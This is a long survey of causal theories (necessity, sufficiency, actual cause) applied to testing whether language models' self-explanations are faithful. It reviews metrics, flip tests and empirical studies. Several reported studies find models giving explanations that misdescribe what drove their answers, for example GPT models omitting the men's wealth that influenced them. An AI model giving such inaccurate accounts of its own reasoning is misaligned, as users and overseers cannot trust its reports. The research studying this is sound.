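# Necessity, sufficiency and actual causation as criteria for faithful model explanations

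## Causal models, counterfactuals and the question of faithfulness

A self-explanation is an account that an AI model, usually a large language model, gives of its own output. It may be a list of the factors that mattered, an edited input that would have led to a different answer, a few sentences of justification, or reasoning that the model writes out before it answers. Each form makes a causal claim. "I chose B because of the figures in the second paragraph" is true only if those figures played a causal role in the choice of B. The theory of causation offers several criteria for such a role, and one can be met when another is not. The figures may have been necessary for the answer, sufficient for it, or what actually produced it on this occasion.

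An explanation is faithful if it accurately describes how the model reached its output, and plausible if it convinces people. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) gave the distinction its present form in this field in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. They took both terms from earlier work and complained that researchers kept conflating them. They describe a judge who sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation as the program's real grounds. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst thing to give such a judge.

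Jacovi and Goldberg set strict rules for evaluating faithfulness. People cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful by reading it, because anyone who understood the model that well would not need the explanation, so human ratings measure plausibility. Better decisions by users don't show that an explanation is faithful either. Suppose a system highlights random content words when its output is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users will find the highlighted words more convincing, so they will trust the correct outputs more and do better at their task, even though none of the highlights show what the model relied on. Faithfulness is also separate from the correctness of the model's answer, since an explanation can accurately describe how the model reached a wrong one.

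Six years later, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, still call self-explanations highly plausible and "questionably faithful". One of their reasons is that a language model generates the explanation by the same process as the answer, with no separate information about that process. *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026) extends the doubt to reports such as "I'm uncertain", which purport to describe a state of the model rather than a step in its reasoning. This is a reason to doubt self-explanations in general, but a particular explanation can be true however the model arrived at it, so it has to be checked against the model.

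Researchers disagree about what makes an explanation faithful. In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026), a faithful explanation mentions inserted text if and only if the insertion changes the model's decision. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict the model's behaviour on related inputs. This second standard seems to me to test for something other than a cause, since an explanation could improve predictions by naming a factor that merely accompanies the real cause. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that three established measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. One of the three deletes everything except the words the explanation cites, and another deletes only those words.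 Shanklin and colleagues conclude that "faithful" names an incompletely specified relation, and that the measures differ partly in the claim they attribute to the explanation. Causal models provide a way to state that claim.

### Causal models and the three levels of question

A structural causal model, as Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl’s Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, define it, has four parts:

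- a set of variables that the model accounts for;
- a set of background factors, whose values come from outside the model;
- an equation for each variable, which gives its value in terms of other variables and background factors;
- a probability distribution over the background factors.

If no variable depends on itself through a loop, the values of the background factors and the equations together determine the values of all the other variables. All the randomness in the model comes from the background factors.

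An intervention, written do(X = x), replaces the equation for X with the constant x and leaves the other equations unchanged. Yₓ(u) denotes the value that Y then takes when the background factors have the values u. A counterfactual applies an intervention to a case that has already happened, keeping the background factors as they were, setting X to a different value and recomputing Y. If the background factors are unknown, the calculation uses all the settings consistent with what happened, each weighted by its probability.

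Judea Pearl, the computer scientist who developed much of this theory, sorts causal questions into three levels, which he calls seeing, doing and imagining (*Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, 2018). Bareinboim and colleagues illustrate all three with an invented disease. A quarter of patients are naturally resistant to it. A drug helps these patients and harms the rest, and doctors mostly prescribe it for a symptom that only resistant patients show.

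At the level of observation, 74% of the patients who took the drug survived, compared with 32% of those who did not take it. For a language model, the corresponding question is whether certain activations (the numbers the network computes on the way to its output) tend to accompany refusals, to use an example from *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026).

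At the level of intervention, the drug turns out to be harmful. If officials gave it to everybody, 25% would survive, and if they gave it to nobody, 40% would. The drug had looked good because most of the people who got it were resistant. For a language model, the question at this level is whether overwriting those activations changes how often it refuses.

The top level covers counterfactual questions, which are about what would have happened if something had been different. One such question is how many of the patients who went without the drug and died would have lived had they taken it. The equations give 2.2%, because nearly all of those patients lacked the resistance and the drug would not have saved them. For a language model, a counterfactual question is whether, on one particular prompt where it complied with a harmful request, a given change to its activations would have made it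 refuse.

Courts similarly ask whether an injury would have happened but for the defendant's act. A but-for cause is a factor without which the outcome would have been different.

Bareinboim and colleagues prove that for almost all causal models, in a technical sense, data from a lower level leave higher-level questions open. Pearl says the gap between the top two levels exists in practice because no experimenter can take people who received a drug and run them again without it. A self-explanation usually belongs on the top level, since it purports to say why this prompt led to this output, but evidence about models often comes from lower levels. Joshi and colleagues reviewed 186 claims in 50 papers on the internals of models and judged that roughly half could bear a stronger causal reading than the evidence supported. That fraction is rough, because the study was a pilot and relied on matching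 verbs such as "encodes" to levels.

### The network as a causal model

Counterfactual questions ought to be easy to answer for a neural network, because one can run it again with a changed input, which is impossible with a patient. According to a blog post from the Stanford AI Lab, deep learning models are closed, deterministic systems in which the causal relation between every pair of components is known. The network is a structural causal model whose designers have all the equations, and giving it an input is an intervention on the input variable. The remaining difficulties are access, randomness and the choice of variables.

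A black-box query consists of choosing an input and observing the output, without seeing the network's weights (the fixed numbers that training produced) or its activations. A person who uses a model through a company's website can only make black-box queries. Internal access is the ability to read and change weights and activations. An auditor who can only send prompts can't inspect or change the model's equations, even if they all exist on a server.

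The network computes a probability for each possible next token, and a separate routine, the sampler, draws one at random. Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, illustrate the consequence with a model that gives its favourite colour as blue, "the color of the sea". When "blue" is replaced with "purple" and the model continues from there, the reply thanks the user for asking. But a fresh run with "blue" left in place also thanks the user, so the change of colour need not be responsible. Replacing the word and sampling afresh is an intervention. The counterfactual is what the model would have written had it picked purple the first time, and finding it requires the sampler to reuse its original random numbers. With those held fixed, the reply becomes that purple is the colour of lavender.

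To hold the background factors fixed, Chatzi and colleagues use a sampler that adds a random number to the logarithm of each token's probability and picks the token with the highest total. The random numbers come from the Gumbel distribution, which is shaped like a lopsided bell. They are the background factors, and one can regenerate them for a second run. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues, 2024) uses the same construction but infers from a finished text what the random numbers could have been. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) reuses recorded random numbers under a changed prompt to generate a version of a student's essay that would earn a different score.

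But the replay depends on an assumption about how the random draws of the actual run relate to those of the imagined one. Any such assumption is called a noise coupling, and a counterfactual about a sampled answer needs one. Many samplers produce the same probabilities from different mechanisms, and Ravfogel and colleagues stress that two causal models can match on every intervention and still disagree about counterfactuals. They justify the Gumbel version by its precedent in the study of human choice and its simplicity.

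According to Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, commercial services return different outputs for the same prompt even at a "temperature" of zero. At that setting the sampler always takes the most probable token, which in theory makes the output repeatable. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) quotes the post's explanation that the load on the server varies, which changes how many requests the machine processes together and so affects the arithmetic. Herrewijnen and colleagues therefore warn against treating a single run as definitive. They add that removing a comma can change a model's answer, even on a perfectly repeatable machine. So when an experimenter deletes a sentence and the answer changes, the sentence's content may not be the reason.

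The network's equations relate enormous numbers of activations, but people want explanations in terms of variables such as the hint, the figures or the tone of the question. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) treats the network as a low-level causal model and researchers' hypotheses about its algorithm as high-level ones, which are good to the extent that they preserve the low-level causal structure. The Stanford post gives the example of a small network that correctly adds three numbers. One hypothesis is that it adds the first two and then adds the third. The weights are all visible, but none is labelled "sum of the first two", so a researcher has to propose that variable and then test whether some part of the network plays its role.

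### The network and the world it describes

A causal model of the network differs from a causal model of what its inputs describe. Beckers (2022), in *Causal Explanations and XAI*, imagines a bank that grants a loan when the applicant's income plus five times their savings exceeds 225,000. Customers with savings above 1,000,000 also rent a safety deposit box. A network trained on past applications might learn to predict approval whenever an application lists a box.

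The entry for the box is then a cause of the network's prediction, but renting a box doesn't help an applicant get approved, because the bank looks at income and savings. If the model explains that it predicted approval because the applicant has a box, the explanation is faithful but would be bad advice. Beckers wants explanations that people can use to decide how to act, which require a causal model of the bank, whereas faithfulness requires only a causal model of the network.

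Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, use separate variables for the true feature of an object and the value that somebody plugs into the algorithm. The plugged-in values cause the output whatever the causal relations outside the computer, which may even run the other way. Pneumonia causes a cough, but the word "cough" in a patient's notes causes a model to output "pneumonia". The separation also lets an experimenter change one input without changing the others. In Beckers's bank example, a higher income leads to higher savings, but the income on the application form can be changed while the savings stay the same. However, *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation* (2024) makes the general point that the effect of changing a model's input does not indicate causation in real life without further conditions.

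### A constructed example

Suppose a language model answers a multiple-choice question, and describe the situation with three variables, each either 1 or 0.

- H is 1 if the prompt hints that the answer is B.
- K is 1 if the question's content lets the model work out B.
- Y is 1 if the model answers B, and 0 if it gives any other answer.

The equation for Y is Y = H or K, where "or" is inclusive. The background factors are whatever led the user to write the prompt that way, and they set H and K. There is no sampling noise, so the same prompt always gets the same answer.

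| H (hint at B) | K (content yields B) | Y (model answers B) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The case to explain is the last row. The prompt contains the hint, the content is enough to work out B, and the model answers B.

An experimenter can produce any of the four rows from outside the model. Deleting the hint sets H to 0, and removing a figure that the calculation needs sets K to 0. Black-box queries are therefore enough to fill in the whole table. A claim is identified if the available kind of data determines whether it is true, so that no two models that agree on all such data could differ on the claim. Which claims are identified depends on what one can do to the model. Joshi and colleagues illustrate this with two iron filings, one of them magnetised. Looking at them, weighing them and picking them up will never tell them apart, but testing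 them with a magnet will do so at once.

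## What different kinds of self-explanation claim

In the constructed example, the prompt hints at B, the content is also enough to work out B, and the model answers B. If the model then explains, "I chose B because of the hint," whether the explanation is true depends on what "because" means.

If the explanation means that the hint was necessary, it is false. With the hint deleted, H is 0 but K is still 1, so the model answers B anyway. If the explanation means that the hint was sufficient, it is true, because the model answers B in both rows of the table where H is 1.

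It could also mean that the hint produced the answer on this occasion, but the table doesn't show whether it did. A hint-first model would look for a hint and, if it found one, copy it without working on the question. A content-first model would do the calculation and turn to the hint only if the calculation failed. Both models fit all four rows. But when the prompt contains both the hint and the figures, only the hint-first model gets its answer from the hint.

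Researchers don't always say which reading they are testing. Herrewijnen and colleagues hold that an explanation is unfaithful if the model credits its prediction to certain input features but makes the same prediction when those features are masked. That follows only if the explanation is read as claiming that the features were necessary. The hint-first model did copy the hint, but it would still have answered B without it.

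### What people mean by causal words

English verbs may mark some of these differences. Lauer and Nadathur (2018), in *Sufficiency causatives*, argue that "cause" asserts necessity and "make" asserts sufficiency. In one of their examples, Alex has back pain and may go to a doctor's walk-in hours if he isn't too tired. His wife books him an appointment and drives him there. She made him go to the doctor, but it sounds odd to say that she caused him to go, since he might have gone anyway. In the opposite case, their version of the Titanic story, a fire in the hull weakened the rivets, but the ship would have survived without an iceberg and a careless captain. One can say that the fire caused the Titanic to sink, but hardly that it made the Titanic sink.

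On this account, "the hint caused me to choose B" is false in the constructed example, but "the hint made me choose B" can be true. Lauer and Nadathur require that the background facts alone do not guarantee the effect, so the second claim can be true only if those facts leave open whether the content yields B. They also set aside cases with two sufficient causes, so applying their account here extends it beyond the cases they cover.

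Other evidence suggests that speakers don't separate "cause" from "make" and "force" so neatly. In *Cause, make, and force as graded causatives*, Cao, White and Lassiter showed 90 people sequences of moves in tic-tac-toe and asked whether one player had "caused", "made" or "forced" the other to play a certain square. The more sufficient the first player's move was for the reply, the more readily people accepted all three verbs, including "caused". Cao and colleagues did not measure necessity, so "cause" may still require it.

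People's judgments about colliding billiard balls are stronger evidence against that requirement. *Causation, Meaning, and Communication* (Beller and Gerstenberg, 2025) discusses a scene in which one ball knocks another through a gate just before a third ball would have done the same. People judge that the first ball caused the second to go through the gate, although the first ball was not necessary for that outcome. In the paper's model, "caused" requires that the event affected how the outcome came about and was either necessary or sufficient for it.

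McHugh (2023), in *Exhaustification in the semantics of cause and because*, proposes two conditions for "because". Given the same background facts, the effect had to happen with the cause and might not have happened without it. If those facts include that the content yields B, "because of the hint" fails the second condition, since the model would have answered B anyway. If they leave open whether the content yields B, the explanation meets both conditions. The same wording can therefore make different claims, so a tester has to state which reading they are testing and what they hold constant.

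In *A Communication-First Account of Explanation*, Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard (2025) take "because X" to mean that X was an actual cause, and they count both causes when either would have been enough. By this standard, "because of the hint" and "because of the content" are both true. Harding and colleagues then ask which true explanation would help the listener most. One of their measures is a game in which the listener is given a random situation and picks one variable to change to try to flip the outcome. Changing the hint flips the model's answer only when the content doesn't yield B, and changing the content flips it only when there is no hint. Hearing about the content is therefore more useful to a user whose prompts rarely contain hints, while an auditor whose questions are too hard for the model needs to hear about the hint.

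### Seven kinds of explanation

A ranked list of factors ("mostly the figures, then the hint") implies that changing the figures would affect the output more than changing the hint. If the list has numbers, each number is a prediction of the size of that factor's effect, for instance on the probability of the answer. A factor's effect depends on what else changes. In the constructed example, deleting either factor alone has no effect, so both would score 0. The Shapley method averages a factor's effect over every order in which one could add the factors to an input that lacks them, and gives each factor a half.

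An explanation that gives an edited input ("had there been no hint, I would have answered C") states a counterfactual about one specific change. In this example the counterfactual is false, though "had there been no hint and no figures, I would have answered something else" is true. This kind of explanation claims that the edited parts, taken together, were necessary. It doesn't claim that each part was necessary unless the model adds that no smaller edit would have changed the answer. If the model samples its answers, the claim also needs a noise coupling.

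Shanklin and colleagues point out that a highlighted passage could mean that the prediction depends on the marked words or that those words suffice to support it. In the constructed example, highlighting the hint is right on the sufficiency reading and wrong on the dependence reading. A redacted passage, where the model returns the input with the important words blanked out, is closer to a necessity claim, since it implies that the answer should no longer follow without those words.

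A general rule ("whenever a prompt hints at B, I answer B") is a claim that the hint is sufficient for the answer across a range of inputs, including ones other than the current prompt. One exception within that range refutes it, unless the rule is qualified with "usually", in which case the rate of exceptions matters. The rule "whenever the content yields B, I answer B" is also true across the four rows. When a prompt meets the conditions of both rules, neither rule shows which factor produced the answer.

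Free text with a "because" can be read in any of the three ways above. Step-by-step reasoning differs because the model writes the steps before the answer and then reads them as input, so the steps can themselves be causes. It is naturally read as claiming that each step contributed to what came after it and that the last one led to the answer. Experimenters test this by editing the steps.

Finally, a model may report an internal process. Asked how it got 42 from 27 + 15, it might reply, "I added the units, then carried." This implies that something inside the network held the sum of the units, something else held the carry, and the network used both to reach 42. A network that estimated the total and looked up the last digit separately would also get 42.

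| Kind | Causal claim | What would make it false |
|---|---|---|
| Ranked list of factors | Changing a higher factor affects the output more than changing a lower one | A lower factor has the larger effect under the stated changes |
| Edited input | With this edit, the model would have given the other answer | The model gives the same answer, or a third one, after the edit |
| Highlighted or redacted passage | The answer depends on these words, or these words are enough for it | The answer survives without the words, or changes when only they remain |
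| General rule | The condition is sufficient for the answer over a range of inputs | An input in the range meets the condition and gets another answer |
| Free-text "because" | The factor was necessary, sufficient or an actual cause | For necessity, the same answer without the factor; for sufficiency, another answer with it; for actual cause, the factor played no part in producing the answer |
| Step-by-step reasoning | The answer came about through the written steps | The model reached the answer by a route that bypasses the steps |
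| Report of an internal process | Internal states played the stated roles in the stated order | No internal state plays the role, or the answer does not depend on the one that seems to |

### Why measures of faithfulness disagree

Shanklin and colleagues break a measure of faithfulness into three choices: which comparisons to make between the original input and altered ones, how to assess the model's response to each, and how to combine the assessments into one score. They rewrite eight published measures in this form. Some give an explanation a higher score if altering the features it cites changes the output, and others if altering everything else leaves the output unchanged.

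To show that the choices matter, they construct a model that uses four features. With all four present, its score for the answer is 20. Removing features 1, 2, 3 and 4 one at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1. Each of three candidate explanations assigns a number to every feature and cites the two with the highest numbers.

| Numbers given to features 1–4 | Features cited | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
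|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Infidelity is the average squared error when an explanation's numbers are used to predict how much the model's score drops as each feature is removed on its own. Sufficiency is the drop in the score when only the cited features are kept, and comprehensiveness is the drop when only the cited features are removed. A different explanation does best on each measure.

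The explanation that exactly predicts the effect of removing any single feature ranks last on the other two measures. Feature 1 matters a great deal when the other three are present, but features 1 and 2 alone give a score of only 1. The proof doesn't show how often such reversals happen with real models.

Shanklin and colleagues think the use of an explanation should guide what it claims, and they apply this idea to US consumer credit. A lender that refuses an application must send the applicant an adverse action notice giving the "principal reasons". Under the official interpretation of the rules, these reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The notices are meant to discourage discrimination and to help applicants correct errors or improve their applications.

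Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed using the Shapley method to choose the reasons. They compare the applicant with a reference profile that the bank would approve, and divide the difference between the two scores among the factors. Shanklin and colleagues show a problem with this method using the example of an applicant with a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit. Together these add 4 points to the risk score, but neither adds anything without the other. Missed payments add 3 points and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The Shapley method assigns 2 of the 4 points to each of the first two factors, so a notice limited to two reasons would list the missed payments and the inquiries. But correcting the figure for credit use alone would remove all 4 points, and if that figure is wrong, the applicant would have no reason to check it after reading the notice.

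Ranking factors by their individual effects doesn't always work. If a penalty applies when either of two factors is bad, and both are bad, correcting one leaves the penalty in place, so the ranking attributes none of the penalty to either factor. The hint and the content are related in the same way. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the purpose of the notices supports comparing the applicant with somebody close to the approval threshold, but doesn't settle how to treat joint effects.

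### What an explanation leaves out

The credit rules also forbid lenders from omitting any principal reason, so a notice can be wrong even if every reason on it is accurate. Self-explanations similarly claim, usually implicitly, that the factors they cite played a part and that no other important factor did.

Lauer and Nadathur's work suggests why listeners hear the second claim. They discuss a defendant, on trial for blocking a coal train in Spokane, Washington, who said, "Climate change made me do it." Strictly, this asserts only that climate change was enough to make him do it. But people also take it to mean he would not have done it otherwise, because they assume he has named the only thing that would have led to the act. Lauer and Nadathur call this inference causal perfection, and the speaker can cancel it. For example, somebody can say that a timetable clash made her drop her second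 major, and add that she would probably have dropped it anyway because of the fees.

Suppose the content-first model explains, "I chose B because the figures give B." This explanation is right about what produced the answer, but a listener may infer that the model would have answered differently without the figures. That inference is false, because the hint would also have led the model to B. The model could prevent the mistake by saying, "The figures give B, and the hint would have led me there anyway."

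The two claims also need different tests. An experimenter can check a cited factor by changing it, but checking that nothing is missing requires a search among everything the model did not mention. Finding one hidden influence refutes the claim that nothing is missing, but no finite number of failed searches establishes it. Planting a hint in the prompt makes the search manageable because the experimenter knows what to look for, but it does not test for other influences.

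### Behaviour or process

Shanklin and colleagues reconstruct eight measures, all of which use only the model's outputs for various inputs. They acknowledge a rival view, that an explanation is faithful if it is a step in the model's internal computation.

One argument for asking only about behaviour is that people want explanations to learn what the model would output in other circumstances. A rejected applicant wants to know what to change, and a developer wants to know which other inputs will trigger the same error. Harding and colleagues build on a view from the philosophy of science that explaining an event means equipping people to answer what-if questions like these. If two networks gave the same output on every possible input, an applicant would have no reason to care which one the lender used. Another argument is that outsiders can check behaviour.

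The argument for describing a model's process is that nobody tests every input, and a true account of the process gives information about the untested ones. If a prompt hints at B but its content yields C, the hint-first model answers B and the content-first model answers C. Anyone who knew how the two models worked could have predicted this, but nobody could have predicted it from the four rows alone.

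Defenders of the behavioural standard can correctly reply that the new prompt is itself a test of behaviour. But that reply fails when two mechanisms would give the same output for every input. If a network adds by some other method, "I added the units, then carried" is false even if the network never gets a sum wrong. What an explanation must match therefore depends on what it claims. Matching behaviour is enough for edited inputs, general rules and ranked lists, which are claims about outputs, but not for reports of internal processes or for a "because" that is meant to name the actual cause. Requiring every explanation to match the process would be too strict, because "had there been no hint, I would have answered C" can be true whatever the internal process is.

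### The objection that models cannot explain themselves

In *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, Sarkar (2024) rejects the idea that models can explain their own outputs. When somebody asks a model to explain an output, the model runs again and predicts more text. If the new run has no access to the weights, activations or training data used in the first, he argues, it is "theoretically impossible" for the explanation to reflect them. Asking for the answer and the explanation in a single prompt doesn't help. Sarkar calls the results "exoplanations", because they stand outside the process they are supposed to explain, and wants chatbots to display a warning. He mentions the New York lawyers who filed a brief with invented cases after asking ChatGPT whether the cases were real and being told that they were.

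Herrewijnen and colleagues repeat his argument and add that asking for an explanation can change the decision itself. This can happen only if the model receives the request before it answers, and the explanation may then concern a decision that the model would not otherwise have made.

Sarkar's argument doesn't show that what a model says about its workings is false, since a statement can be true without coming from introspection. His premise is also too strong for transformers, the usual design of language models. When a transformer explains an answer in the same conversation, it draws on activations computed for the earlier text, including those that fed into the answer, though this doesn't establish that it uses them to explain itself.

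His own examples of genuine explanation don't all use the model's internals either. They include LIME and SHAP, which typically alter the input and record how the output changes. A model that could correctly predict these changes would give the same information.

Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, used existing methods to collect correct answers to three kinds of question about a target model, then trained several models to give these answers directly. The questions were about which inputs activate a given internal feature, what happens to the output when an activation from another run replaces the original, and what happens when part of the input is removed. One example removes the words "Hint: B" from a question about the first US president. They found that, for all three kinds of question, a copy of the target generally learned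 to explain it better than other models did, even more capable ones.

The advantage may come more from similarity between the models than from self-knowledge. In one test of describing the internal activations of Llama-3.1-8B, a trained copy of that model scored 50 out of 100, and Llama-3-8B, a close relative, scored 49. Qwen3-8B, a model of similar size from another developer, scored 21, and the much larger Llama-3.1-70B scored at most 34. Training also changed the copy but not the target, so strictly speaking, one model was explaining another.

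Even so, these results are evidence against the claim that a language model's explanations can't be grounded in its workings. The training also determines what kind of claim the explanations make. A model that learns to predict what happens when the hint is removed learns to make necessity claims. In the constructed example, it would correctly report that removing the hint changes nothing, which is true of both the hint-first model and the content-first model.

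## Testing whether a stated factor was necessary

A model that says "without the hint, I would have answered differently" is claiming that the hint was necessary. Judea Pearl's probability of necessity, or PN, measures how likely such a claim is to be true. Suppose a factor X had the value x and an output Y occurred. PN is the probability that Y would not have occurred if X had had some other value x′ instead:

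PN = P(Yₓ′ = 0 | X = x, Y = 1)

The part after the bar limits the question to cases where both the factor and the output were present.

In the constructed example, an auditor might have a log that shows whether each prompt hinted at B and whether the model answered B, but not the questions themselves. Suppose the content yields B in 70% of prompts, both among those with the hint and among those without it. Then 30% of the hinted prompts that got the answer B would have got another answer without the hint, so PN for the hint is 0.3. If the auditor reads one of the questions and sees that its content yields B, PN for that prompt drops to 0.

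A self-explanation is about one prompt, which determines both H and K. A deterministic model's equations give a single answer for any alternative x′, so PN is 1 if that answer differs from the original and 0 if it doesn't. When the prompt contains the hint and the content also yields B, PN is 0 for each. For a model that samples its answers, PN can lie anywhere from 0 to 1, and black-box queries usually only narrow it to a range.

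### The choice of alternative

"Without the hint" could mean that the experimenter deletes the hint or replaces it with a hint at C. The constructed example treats both as H = 0, but the hint-first model responds to them differently. It calculates B if the hint is deleted, but copies the new hint and answers C if the hint is replaced. PN for the original hint is therefore 0 compared with no hint and 1 compared with a hint at C. The content-first model calculates B in both cases, so PN is 0 for both comparisons.

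Real models also respond differently when a factor is removed than when it is replaced. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet which of two men was generally incompetent. Both men had signed up to help with a library's bake sale. A low-income man was asking for help with the measurements, while a rich man was double-checking the oven temperature. The models nearly always chose "undetermined".

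When the experimenters removed the information about wealth, both GPT models often chose the man asking for help. When they instead swapped the two men's wealth, GPT-3.5 became more than twice as likely to choose the man asking for help, who was now the rich one. Claude's answers stayed the same in both tests. The GPT models' explanations mentioned the ambiguity of the question but not the men's wealth.

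Matton and colleagues think the first result reflects safety training that makes models reluctant to judge people once a question mentions their social identity. The second result shows that it also mattered which man was rich. An experimenter who had only removed the information would have missed this.

### One factor or several

In the constructed example, the hint and the content are necessary only as a pair. Factors can also be necessary individually but not as a pair. Suppose a model correctly classifies "The film was not bad" and edited versions of it. Deleting "not" flips its answer from positive to negative, and so does changing "bad" to "good", but making both changes leaves the answer positive. Testing several factors together therefore can't replace testing each one separately, or vice versa.

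Often no single word in a text is necessary for a model's answer. In *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025) had two language models classify the sentiment of 1,000 short texts. They redacted one word at a time to find the word whose removal most reduced the probability of the model's answer. Redacting that word changed the answer for only 34% of the texts with the smaller model and 30% with the larger one, so even the most influential word was usually not necessary.

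The choice of replacement affected the results here too. When Doi and colleagues replaced the most influential word with one that suggested a different answer, the larger model's figure rose to 44%, while the smaller model's hardly changed.

### The flip test

The flip test checks a claim of necessity by making the change that the explanation describes. It has four steps:

1. Ask the model for its answer.
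2. Ask it to edit the input so that its answer would change, or to list the words that its answer depends on.
3. Apply the edit, or redact the listed words.
4. Start a fresh session, give the model the altered input with the original question, and see whether the answer changes as the explanation implies.

Researchers had long used similar tests on explanations from separate algorithms. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (Madsen, Chandar and Reddy, 2024) adapts them to explanations that models give of their own answers. In one example, Llama 2 rejects a candidate for a senior software engineering job. When asked to change at most five words of the CV so that it would accept the candidate, the model changes "Bachelor in Biology" to "BSc in CS". In a new session it accepts the edited CV, so the biology degree was necessary for the rejection, at least compared with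 a degree in computer science.

The new session is important because the first conversation contains a request for the opposite answer. A model with that request still in its context might change its answer to comply, regardless of what the CV contained.

When the model lists important words, the experimenters replace them with a redaction marker and allow "unknown" as an answer. The explanation passes if the model can no longer classify the text. In a third version of the test, the model redacts the words itself. Both versions test whether the chosen words were jointly necessary, and a model could pass by choosing every word in the text. Madsen and colleagues didn't see this happen, but Doi and colleagues consider it unfair to compare explanations that redact different numbers of words, so they allowed only one redacted word in their main tests.

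Madsen and colleagues tested five models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families on four tasks. No kind of explanation was reliable across all models and tasks. On film reviews, edited inputs worked best for Llama 2, lists of words for Mistral, and redacted texts for the larger Falcon model. The larger Llama 2 model's edited inputs consistently passed only on film reviews, while its lists of words did well only on two other tasks. Rewording the request made little difference, and it hardly mattered whether the prompt asked what "you" or a human would answer.

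A model can pass the flip test without self-knowledge. Madsen and colleagues point out that if a model imitates people well both when it classifies texts and when it edits them, its edits will match its own behaviour. For example, it can turn a bad review into a good one because it has learned what good reviews look like. The edit still correctly shows what the model would have answered. But such a model may fail the test when its behaviour differs from what people would expect, which is when an explanation is most useful.

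### Edits that are too large or too small

An edit can flip the answer and still reveal little about what the answer depended on. To measure how much larger than necessary an edit is, we need to know the smallest edit that would have flipped the answer. Finding that edit is close to impossible with ordinary text because there are too many possible edits to try.

Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, avoided this problem by using three small prediction tasks whose inputs had only two to four features. The models predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000, whether a house cost more than $1.5 million, or whether a patient had heart disease. The first two tasks had between 1,600 and 1,920 possible inputs and the third had 1,936, so the experimenters could ask a model about every one and find the nearest input that would have changed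 its prediction.

When models were asked only for an edit that would flip the prediction, their edits usually worked. OpenAI's o3 succeeded every time on all three tasks, but its edits were much larger than necessary. On a scale where 1 is the distance from one extreme of the dataset to the other, they overshot the nearest successful edit by an average of 0.16 for income, 0.42 for house prices and 0.50 for heart disease. When o3 had to change a house so that it would predict a price above $1.5 million, 46% of its edits described the largest house in the dataset, with five bedrooms, four bathrooms, four floors and 10,000 square feet. That edit is valid, but a reader can't tell from it whether the number of bedrooms mattered.

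When asked for the smallest possible edit, the models often proposed edits that were too small to change the prediction, and these were false statements about the model's behaviour. On the income task, the average share of edits that worked across the seven models fell from 97% to 36%, though the successful edits were close to the smallest possible. Averaged over all models and tasks, the edit was exactly the smallest successful one 3% of the time under the first prompt and 15% under the second.

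Mayne and colleagues considered several causes of the failures. Unstable predictions were not the main cause, at least for Llama 3.3 70B on the income task, where 91% of the failed edits failed under all 50 rewordings of the prediction prompt. Difficulty in measuring distances may have held back the weaker models, but o3 always picked the nearest of four options in a separate test. In the 30 reasoning traces the researchers read, DeepSeek-R1 70B didn't try to predict its own answers, and it often wrote as though the predictions came from another model that it couldn't check. Telling it to predict its own behaviour raised its success rate on house prices only from 21% to 23%.

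Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, obtained more encouraging results on ordinary text. They gave the flip test to ten Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). The models classified film reviews and decided whether one statement follows from another. The share of a model's edits that flipped its answer rose with model size, by about 12 percentage points per doubling, with a rank correlation of 0.87.

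| Task and model family | Smallest model's flip rate | Largest model's flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, Llama | 4% | 89% |
| Film reviews, Qwen | 12% | 87% |
| Inference, Llama | 20% | 89% |
| Inference, Qwen | 51% | 94% |

These figures don't contradict Mayne and colleagues, because Kalyvas and colleagues measured how close each edit was to the original text, not how close it was to the smallest edit that would have worked. In their illustrative example, a model changes "dull, predictable, and failed to engage the audience" to "engaging, enjoyable, and pleasantly surprising", but a shorter edit might also have flipped the answer. They ask the model for an edit that would change what "the classifier" predicts, and their standard prompt doesn't tell the model that it is the classifier. Larger models may therefore do better largely because they edit better and understand sentiment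 better. Among the models Mayne and colleagues tested, general ability had no clear relation to success at finding edits that were both small and effective.

Kalyvas and colleagues also asked the model to identify the important words first and then change only those. The edits usually became smaller and overlapped more with the passages people had marked as evidence, but they did not consistently flip the answer more often. For the largest Qwen model, the flip rate on film reviews fell from 94% to 83%. People judging the explanations by reading them might well have preferred the less accurate ones.

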